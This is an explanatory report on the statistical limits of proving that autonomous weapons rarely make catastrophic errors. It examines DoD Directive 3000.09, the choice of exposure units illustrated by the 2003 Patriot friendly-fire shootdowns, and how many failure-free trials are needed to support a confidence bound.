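# Statistical limits of demonstrating rare-failure rates for autonomous weapons

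## The safety claim at issue and the rules that call for it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and several armed forces are now building ones that go out and look for targets. A common worry is that they will make rare but terrible mistakes, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft or striking a school. Anyone who wants to field the weapon has to show that it almost never makes such mistakes, and the obvious method is to test it many times and count the errors. How much this method can prove is a statistical question, and it is harder to answer because an enemy may change tactics after the tests are over.

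A commander or a legislator would want a safety claim of roughly this form: "this weapon commits a catastrophic error in fewer than one engagement in 10,000, with 95% confidence, under these conditions". The figures are illustrative. The claim has four parts (an event, a rate, a level of confidence and a set of conditions), and any of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

The event being counted is a catastrophic error, and someone has to decide before the tests what qualifies as one. If a navy counts only errors involving friendly aircraft, its figure may be correct but still leave out a fishing boat that stray rounds hit behind the target.

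The rate is one in 10,000 per engagement, and its practical effect depends on how often the weapon fires. At exactly that rate, and if errors occur independently, a force that fights 1,000 engagements has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic error. Over 10,000 engagements, the chance is 63%. Modern wars can involve many engagements in a short time. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. NOTUS was describing help with planning, not an autonomous weapon, but at that tempo an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean a catastrophic error every ten days on average.

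The confidence level is how strongly the test results support the claimed failure rate. A weapon may be that safe even though its testers have run far too few trials to show it. Or they may have run many trials that were nearly identical, in which case the claimed 95% confidence is not justified.

The conditions limit where the claim applies. Even sound results from a desert range in clear weather, against targets that do not try to deceive the weapon, give a commander very little evidence of how it would perform in a crowded strait in fog.

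### Which weapons count

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. One weapon that meets it is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships of the US and allied navies. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without the crew's approval, because a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too slow. The crew can stop it, but it still counts as an autonomous weapon system because the directive includes weapons that an operator only supervises.

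The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is an offensive example. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles, detects radar signals and dives onto a source, without anyone having selected that particular radar beforehand. An ordinary homing missile also guides itself, but to a target that a person has chosen, so the directive calls it "semi-autonomous". A weapon is also semi-autonomous if a person chooses a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but not if the person chooses only a type of target, such as any tank of a given model.

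*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The choice of definition affects which errors a test can find. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war in Iran, reportedly because outdated records listed it as a military facility. If the munition hit the coordinates it was given, such a strike would count as a success in tests of the munition alone.

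### What a confidence bound means

Testers can only estimate a weapon's true error rate from the errors they observe in a finite number of trials. A confidence bound is an upper limit on the true rate, calculated from those results. The procedure for calculating it sets that limit too low no more than a stated share of the time.

Suppose 1,000 weapon programmes each ran trials and correctly calculated a 95% bound. The true error rate would lie above the bound in no more than about 50 of them, and nobody could tell from the results which ones. The 95% therefore describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses, and a programme that reports a 95% bound is relying on that reliability.

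A 95% confidence level does not mean that 95% of engagements will go well, or that there is a 95% probability that this weapon's error rate is below the limit. Calculating a probability for the error rate requires an assumption about how likely various error rates were before any testing, and for a new weapon reasonable people will start from very different assumptions.

The bound also should not be read as an estimate of the true error rate, which may be much lower. A flawless weapon that completes 100 trials without an error still has a 95% upper bound of about 3%, because a weapon that errs 3% of the time would also complete 100 trials without an error about one time in 20. One hundred trials are too few to tell the two weapons apart. Enthusiasts who cite a clean test record as proof of safety and critics who cite a high bound as proof of danger are both claiming more than the evidence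 supports.

The remaining 5% covers only bad luck in the sample of trials. A programme can correctly calculate 95% confidence and still be wrong because the test range was nothing like the war, observers missed errors, or the enemy has acquired decoys since the tests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department reissued it in January 2023. Its main rule on testing requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through verification and validation, which check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose, and then through realistic developmental and operational tests. Together with training, doctrine and tactics, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that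 the weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

An adaptive adversary is an enemy who observes the weapon and changes tactics in response. A countermeasure is anything that enemy does to make the weapon miss, misfire or misidentify a target. The directive's definition of "failure" covers jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) as well as software bugs and human error. If an enemy lures the weapon into striking a bus, the strike therefore still counts as a failure that the programme was supposed to make unlikely.

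The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements (force used on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack) to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything, though it would then be useless. The standard therefore trades safety against mission objectives, but the directive does not specify how much risk is acceptable in exchange for meeting them.

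Unlike the sample claim, the directive doesn't specify a rate or a confidence level, though it defines the event and describes the conditions in words. "Sufficient confidence" has no percentage attached, and it cannot mean statistical confidence because training and doctrine contribute to it. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for supplying the missing values, and oversees "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Before development begins, reviewers must also verify that the test plans will establish reliability to a standard that suits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

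There is a decent case for leaving the number out, because the directive covers everything from non-lethal devices to guided missiles, and a single rate would be far too strict for some of them and far too lax for others. But without a number, "sufficient" comes to mean whatever the reviewers accept. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and two of those officials and a third must approve them again before fielding. Defensive weapons such as Phalanx, which work under an operator's supervision against incoming attacks, are exempt from this senior review but not from testing. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notification of these waivers.

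Outsiders have not been able to infer from the approved weapons what error rate reviewers have tolerated. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive has two provisions for enemies who adapt after the tests. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures its makers expect have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The service that owns a fielded weapon must also watch for changes in the design or operational environment that call for more testing. These provisions imply that a test result can go out of date, but they don't help with engagements that happen after the enemy changes tactics and before anyone notices.

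### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

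It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. It does not seem to have announced a new text, and the January 2023 wording is still the latest that outsiders can quote with confidence. It is therefore an open question whether the phrases about sufficient confidence and adaptive adversaries will survive.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing. It defines reliability much as an engineer would, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It defines robustness separately, to include performance outside the intended conditions. It sets no failure rate for either. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standardized methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could in principle settle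 how to calculate and report a bound, but the public may never see all of them because the memorandum provides for appropriate classification levels.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in an allied country after a grave incident, which would give a foreign adversary reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. If Gallego is right, some enemies will deliberately try to trigger rare failures, and the failure rate in tests would be a poor guide to the rate in war.

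The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it also defines and regulates weapons that engage targets with no further human input. It therefore does not guarantee what a Defense Department official told NOTUS, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". If a person did confirm every target, the relevant error rate would be that of the person and the machine together, and the tests would have to include the person.

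### How the rules work in practice

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a related set of rules, the Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI". According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed 10 officials working on 10 weapons and tools that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

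The survey covered 10 projects, a small share of the 378 uses of AI that the department counted in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the 10 were at an early stage, and not all were autonomous weapons. The guidelines come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. The survey therefore cannot show that any weapon broke Directive 3000.09. It is still troubling that three of the 10 officials could not say whether their project would have monitoring, because the directive relies on monitoring to detect changes in an enemy's tactics.

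The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. It had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define roles more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, NPR reports.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing across the services and has to judge whether tests provide "sufficient confidence", has shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and an end to contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which drew on another GAO review. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year, though staffing later recovered in part. Because the directive sets no number,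 how well the standard works depends on the judgement of this smaller staff.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would need a means for a human to intervene or end an engagement, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The test office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, a requirement taken almost word for word from the directive. The article's account of the draft includes no numerical error rate.

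The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision for the statistical problem, because near misses are more common than catastrophes and so give analysts something to count. To calculate a rate, analysts would also need to know how many engagements took place without incident. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. That would bring errors like the one at the Iranian school closer to the directive's scope.

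### Where people disagree

The directive rests on the view that good testing, supported by training and doctrine, can provide enough assurance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who was tasked with updating it in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less worried than others about possible changes to the text because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. That trust has some basis, since soldiers have every reason to dislike a weapon that might kill them. But wanting a reliable weapon doesn't enable them to tell whether they have one, and very few of the units that use a weapon will ever see an error that occurs once in 10,000 engagements.

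Others hold that no feasible amount of testing would be enough, because the errors are too rare to show up in the trials a military can afford and the enemy will change the conditions afterwards. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued more narrowly that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for use in fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to let the Pentagon remove contract safeguards against that use. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Better models could in time resolve Anthropic's objection but would not by themselves resolve the statistical one, because a better weapon still needs trials to show that it is better.

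A third camp thinks the weapon should be compared with soldiers doing the same task, not held to an absolute error rate. NSPM-11 implies a similar comparison when it says AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This standard could be much easier to meet if soldiers err often, but someone would have to measure how often they do. Secretary Hegseth made a different comparison in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". An official who accepts that argument could approve a weapon on quite weak test evidence and still describe its error rate as acceptable, and the directive's wording would not rule this out.

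## Defining the catastrophic error and the unit of exposure

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and both must be defined before an official can call the rate acceptable. Most of the public argument is about the errors, but the choice of what counts as an opportunity can matter more. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The error rate was about one in five or about one in a million, depending on what counts as an opportunity for error.

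### What makes an engagement unintended

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls the catastrophic error an unintended engagement. The term covers force used on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (orders on when and at whom troops may fire) allow.

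Because this definition depends on what people intended, it can leave out some terrible errors. If outdated records misled the commanders who ordered the strike on the Iranian girls' school, they intended to hit that building but not to hit a school, and the directive doesn't specify which of those facts matters. Tan describes a related case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts down single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether anyone selected them. Testers who ran this scenario would have to decide for themselves which hits were errors.

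The 2012 directive referred to force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, while the 2023 revision refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch objected that this seems to narrow the definition. On its reading, the definition would still cover a weapon that targeted a civilian, but not one that harmed civilians indirectly by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition to cover anything the weapon targets that it was not designed to target.

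Both readings have some merit. If a battery fires at a friendly aircraft and misses, the event now counts even though it caused no damage, which helps anyone trying to count rare errors. But if a strike wrecks a power station next to the target, the event counts only if someone judges the collateral damage unacceptable.

The revision also loosened the testing requirement. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, while the current text requires "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls this a softer requirement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

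### Why "unacceptable" depends on judgement

The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates, so it permits some harm to civilians. Suppose a weapon destroys a truck and kills three passers-by. A reviewer may well accept the deaths if the truck held a missile that was about to hit a city, but not if it held an army's spare blankets. The weapon behaved identically in both cases, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from its records which strike was the error.

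Rules of engagement also affect the count of unintended engagements. If two forces used identical weapons in identical ways, the one with looser rules would report fewer. An error rate from one campaign may therefore not apply to the next, even if the weapon, the terrain and the enemy stay the same.

A programme can avoid some of this by counting outcomes, such as every engagement that kills a civilian. Outcomes are easier to check, but the count includes deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted, which are not errors by the weapon. Publishing both this count and the count of errors would probably be best, so that outsiders can see how much of a low error rate depends on what reviewers excused.

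### Which errors are catastrophic

A catastrophic engagement error is an unintended engagement that causes more than a stated level of harm. At least four kinds of event could qualify, and a weapon may be very good at avoiding one kind but poor at avoiding another.

Attacks on friendly forces are the easiest to count, because a squadron knows when it has lost an aircraft. Friendly forces can carry equipment that identifies them, so the error rate depends partly on how well that equipment works. Gallego asked the Pentagon about friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. A count that covered all three would include cases in which a person made the final decision on bad advice.

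Attacks on civilians are much harder to count. Civilians carry no such equipment, and they often die in places that the attacking force does not control and may never visit. The threshold for counting an attack is also contestable, and a programme that counts only engagements with ten or more civilian deaths will report a far lower error rate than one that counts every death.

A strike on a protected site, such as a hospital or a school, can be catastrophic even if the building is empty. The mistake may lie in a database of sites rather than in the weapon's software. A site can also lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, so investigators need to know what was happening there at the time of the strike.

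The hardest event to test for is an attack that widens a conflict, because the harm depends on how another government reacts. If a drone sinks a neutral country's patrol boat, the result could be an apology, the loss of an allied base or a war. No test range can reproduce that reaction, so testers would have to count something simpler, such as any attack on a neutral vessel.

### The Pentagon's severity scale

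The directive requires programmes to follow *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's general standard for system safety. Under it, engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a matrix combines these into a risk rating. According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, a mishap is "catastrophic" if it could result in death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact or a loss of more than $10 million. The lower categories are critical, marginal and negligible.

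The probability levels are frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable, with a further level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. In the matrix that NDIA reproduces, a catastrophic hazard is a high risk at the first three levels, a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. Rating even an improbable catastrophic hazard above low seems right for errors of this kind.

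The severity scale is too coarse at the top for autonomous weapons. The death of one soldier, the destruction of an airliner and the loss of an expensive unoccupied drone all fall into the same category. An attack that injures nobody and does little damage could rank as negligible even if it brought a neutral country into the war. Programmes may use their own definitions if they get formal approval, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* sets out severity categories and probability levels for aircraft. A weapons programme could likewise seek approval to add a category for mass casualties.

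Civilian harm entered the standard only in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the change, which defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations. The definition applies whether or not anyone intended or accepted the harm. A lawful strike that kills two civilians whose deaths the commander expected causes civilian harm under the safety standard but may not be an unintended engagement under the directive. Two offices in the same department could therefore correctly report different counts for the same weapon.

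The probability level assigned to an error depends on the unit of exposure. The standard describes the levels in terms of the life of an item, and its appendix adds example figures. "Remote" runs from one in a million up to one in a thousand, and "probable" from one in a hundred up to one in ten. If a programme counts per engagement, a catastrophic error rate of one in 10,000 is remote. If each weapon fights 1,000 engagements in its life, the chance of an error per lifetime is a little under 10%, which is probable. Counting per lifetime therefore raises the same weapon's risk rating from serious to high, and a more senior official has to accept the risk.

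### Who decides that an error happened

After an incident, the force that fired often investigates itself, as the US Army did after the 2003 shootdowns. The Air Force and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, held separate inquiries. Even so, the Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. The destruction of a house in a contested town will usually get much less scrutiny.

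Official counts can also change greatly after a war. In 1991 the Pentagon credited Patriot with protecting Israel and Saudi Arabia from dozens of Iraqi Scud missiles. A congressional report the next year found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only 9% of launches, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that some analysts concluded Patriot may have missed every Scud it targeted. Errors that nobody expects are easier to miss than the successes in these disputes, which everyone was looking for.

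Near misses are even easier to leave out of an error count. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, caused by identification problems in Patriot's automatic mode. An analyst who counted only shootdowns of friendly aircraft would have recorded no errors. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks the Army came out of that war trusting the automatic mode too much.

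Unnoticed errors make the apparent error rate lower than the true one. If observers notice half of all errors, the noticed rate is half the true rate, so demonstrating a noticed rate below one in 10,000 shows only that the true rate is below one in 5,000. If they notice a tenth, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. More trials do not fix this, because observers keep missing the same share. Observers may notice nearly every error on an instrumented range but few of the civilian deaths in war, so a weapon's combat record could look better than its test record even if it performs worse in combat.

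### Exposure units and how to convert them

The exposure unit is the denominator of the error rate. It can be an engagement, an object observed, or a sortie. An engagement is one decision to attack that is carried out. An object observed is one thing the weapon had to classify, whether or not it fired. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, either the weapon itself or a friendly aircraft it might hit. Analysts can also count hours of operation or whole campaigns.

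The expected number of errors in a campaign is the rate per unit, *p*, multiplied by the number of units, *N*. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At a rate of one in 10,000 per engagement, the expected number of errors in a campaign of 10,000 engagements is 1. The chance of no errors is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. This includes a 37% chance of exactly one error and a 26% chance of two or more.

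A campaign with an expected count of one catastrophic error could have none or several. If a single fault can cause many errors at once, both extremes become more likely even if the expected count stays at one.

Converting an error rate from one unit to another requires the ratio between the units, which usually depends on the war. Suppose a loitering munition wrongly attacks something once per 1,000 hours in the air. If targets are plentiful and it circles for two hours per engagement, it makes one error per 500 engagements. If targets are scarce and it circles for ten hours, it makes one per 100. An enemy could therefore raise the error rate per engagement fivefold by keeping its radars switched off, without changing the hourly rate.

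### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot uses a radar to detect and identify objects in the air and a computerized control station to manage its missile launches. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely.

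In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot system was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On 22 or 23 March (accounts differ), a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Iraq-Kuwait border after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams, were returning from a strike mission. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) reports that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

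On 24 March a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, according to SpaceNews. When the aircraft's instruments warned that the battery was about to fire, the pilot attacked the battery's radar. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy one.

Commanders had by then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. Hawley recounts that a battalion-level officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired a missile, which destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

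An Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and therefore recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blame does not affect the error count under the current directive, because its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The F-16 incident is harder to classify. Patriot did not fire, so it committed no unintended engagement, but its behaviour led one friendly force to attack another.

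The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The coded radio signals that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had "performed very poorly", as they had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other air defence systems. Crews were trained to trust the software and used a largely automatic protocol that suited heavy missile attacks but not the war they were in. Over 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

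### One record, many error rates

The Board also estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries numbered "in the millions", so even very improbable failures could lead to a shootdown. It did not explain its calculation, but 41,000 sorties multiplied by about 60 batteries gives roughly 2.5 million. The table divides the two shootdowns by that figure and by several others.

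| Exposure unit | Number in the campaign | Shootdowns per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Battery | about 60 | 1 in 30 |
| Day of operation by one battery | about 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Friendly sortie | about 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observation of a friendly aircraft by one battery | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

Patriot's error rate per engagement is about 3,700 times its rate per sortie and more than 200,000 times its rate per observation. If the limit is one in 10,000, the rate per sortie is about half the limit, while the rate per engagement is about 1,800 times the limit.

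All three denominators are uncertain. The 11 engagements are the nine ballistic missiles plus the two aircraft, but one briefing to the Board covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that a count of volleys would be higher. The figure of 1,800 battery-days is right only if every battery operated throughout the 30 days. The figure of 2.5 million counts every flight as one that every battery could have seen, which is surely too generous. If batteries saw a tenth of those flights, the rate per observation would be about one in 120,000. Counting every radar sweep as a separate observation would give a far lower rate.

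The rates in the table are also based on only two shootdowns. If shootdowns were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the average number per campaign of this kind would be 6.3, so all the true rates could be about three times as high as those in the table.

Patriot's defenders and critics used different denominators at the time. Major General Stanley Green, the Army's top air defender, told Stars and Stripes that more than 15,800 sorties had flown over Iraq by mid-April, and that two shootdowns meant "99.8 percent success". The correct figure is 99.99%. Victoria Samson, an analyst at a Washington think tank, objected that Patriot was supposed to be defending against missiles, not aircraft. She could have added that two of Patriot's 11 engagements, about 18%, were against its own side.

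Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per sortie is the chance that a friendly battery shoots down a pilot on a given flight, while the rate per engagement is the chance that a target is friendly once the system has decided to fire. An operator deciding whether to leave the system in automatic mode needs the rate per engagement, and 18% is alarming. A commander deciding whether to deploy Patriot at all should compare the expected friendly losses over the campaign with the harm the intercepted missiles would have done.

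The rate per engagement also depends heavily on how many real targets the enemy provides. Suppose Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft. The error rate per engagement would have fallen from 18% to 0.2%, though just as many friendly personnel would have died and the weapon would have been no better at recognizing friendly aircraft. A manufacturer whose tests include many real targets and few friendly aircraft can therefore report a low rate per engagement from which a commander could learn very little about a war like the one in Iraq.

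The Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which could give a battery fewer occasions to mistake one for a threat. Fewer aircraft would then be shot down in a campaign, even if the error rate per remaining observation stayed the same.

A usable claim must give readers enough information to make these conversions. For a system like Patriot, the claim might be that a battery in automatic mode fires at a friendly aircraft in fewer than one in a million tracks, with 95% confidence. The programme would define a track as one aircraft that one battery follows without a break, and count a launch as an error even if the missile misses. It would also name an independent panel to classify each launch, estimate how many errors observers miss, and state which identification equipment the aircraft carry and which countermeasures the enemy uses. It would also forecast the number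 of tracks. If a 30-day campaign produces two million, batteries that only just meet the limit would be expected to fire on friendly aircraft twice.

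## How many failure-free trials a given bound requires

To claim with 95% confidence that a Patriot battery fires at a friendly aircraft in fewer than one in a million tracks, a programme needs about three million test tracks without such an error. If it counts engagements instead and sets the limit at one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 error-free engagements. Both figures come from the same simple algebra as RAND's mileage estimates for self-driving cars.

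### The zero-failure formula

A trial is one test occasion on which the error could occur and testers would notice it. If the weapon's true error rate is *p*, it passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To rule out an error rate of *p* at 95% confidence, testers need a run so long that a weapon with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

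(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Changing the confidence level changes only the 3, which becomes 1.6 for 80% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

| Limit on the error rate | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
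| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.6 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The number of trials required depends much more on the failure-rate limit than on the confidence level. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% nearly triples the number, while making the limit ten times stricter multiplies it by ten. A programme that can't run 30,000 trials will therefore gain little by accepting less confidence.

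Roltsch (2025) explains in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* that testers often accept a "consumer's risk" of 20%, meaning the chance that a system that misses its requirement will pass the test. This corresponds to 80% confidence, which Roltsch describes as a trade-off against the cost of testing. That seems reasonable for an office computer system that might crash too often. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that might shoot down an airliner, because a weapon with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass one time in five.

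The same results can also support several claims. *Reliability Demonstration*, from the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, gives the example of a system that fails five times in 500 hours. Its makers can claim an average of at least 50 hours between failures with 93% confidence, or at least 100 hours with 38% confidence. A reader who sees only the number of hours cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

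### What an error costs, and what happens to good weapons

If the weapon makes an error during the tests, the programme can still support its claim, but it needs more trials. Testers again look for the number of trials at which a weapon exactly at the limit would make so few errors only 5% of the time. For a limit of *p*, that number is about 4.7/*p* with one error and 6.3/*p* with two. If the limit is one in 10,000, the programme needs about 47,000 trials with one error and 63,000 with two. At that limit, the first error adds roughly 17,500 trials.

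Before they start, testers have to decide how many errors to allow. Suppose they plan for none, see one, and then extend the test to the number of trials required when one error is allowed. The chance of passing a weapon whose error rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If they are willing to extend the test a second time, the chance is about 9.4%. The British manual describes "sequential" test plans, which avoid this problem by setting criteria in advance for accepting, rejecting or continuing. These tests usually finish sooner than a test of fixed length, but some take longer, which makes them harder to budget for.

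A zero-failure test can also fail weapons that meet the limit. If the limit is one error in 10,000 trials, a weapon with a true error rate of one in 100,000 would average 0.3 errors in 29,956 trials, which gives it about a 26% chance of failing the test. A weapon with an error rate of half the limit would fail about 78% of the time.

A test's power is the chance that a good weapon passes it. High power reduces the risk that a good weapon is rejected, which protects the maker and any soldiers who would benefit from the weapon, whereas confidence protects the buyer from accepting a bad one. According to Roltsch, testers often aim for about 80% power. To have an 80% chance of passing a zero-failure test at 95% confidence, a weapon must have a true failure rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit.

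A programme can get more power by running more trials and allowing some errors. With about 63,000 trials and two permitted errors, the weapon with an error rate of one in 100,000 fails the test less than 3% of the time instead of 26%. The confidence is still 95%, but the test is more than twice as long.

Officials who know that a test often fails good weapons can use that as an excuse when their own weapon fails. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems tells project managers to consider beforehand the political pressure to ignore a bad result. It also reports that demonstrations commonly calculate the maker's risk for a system that meets the requirement, but the buyer's risk for one that is only half as reliable, which it says can be regarded as heavily biased towards the maker. For an autonomous weapon, such a test would give the stated confidence only that the error rate is below twice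 the limit.

### The 1% limit for cluster munitions

A zero-failure demonstration is quite feasible for the US limit on unexploded bomblets. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters from a few dozen to hundreds of bomblets. Those that fail to explode, known as duds, can remain dangerous for decades.

In June 2008 the Department of Defense decided that any cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019). The rule on use never took effect, because in November 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan issued a new policy that let commanders use munitions above the limit in extreme situations and set no deadline for replacing them. The 1% figure remained a standard for new purchases, but only as one of three criteria, and a new munition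 must meet at least one of them, according to The Monitor's *United States*.

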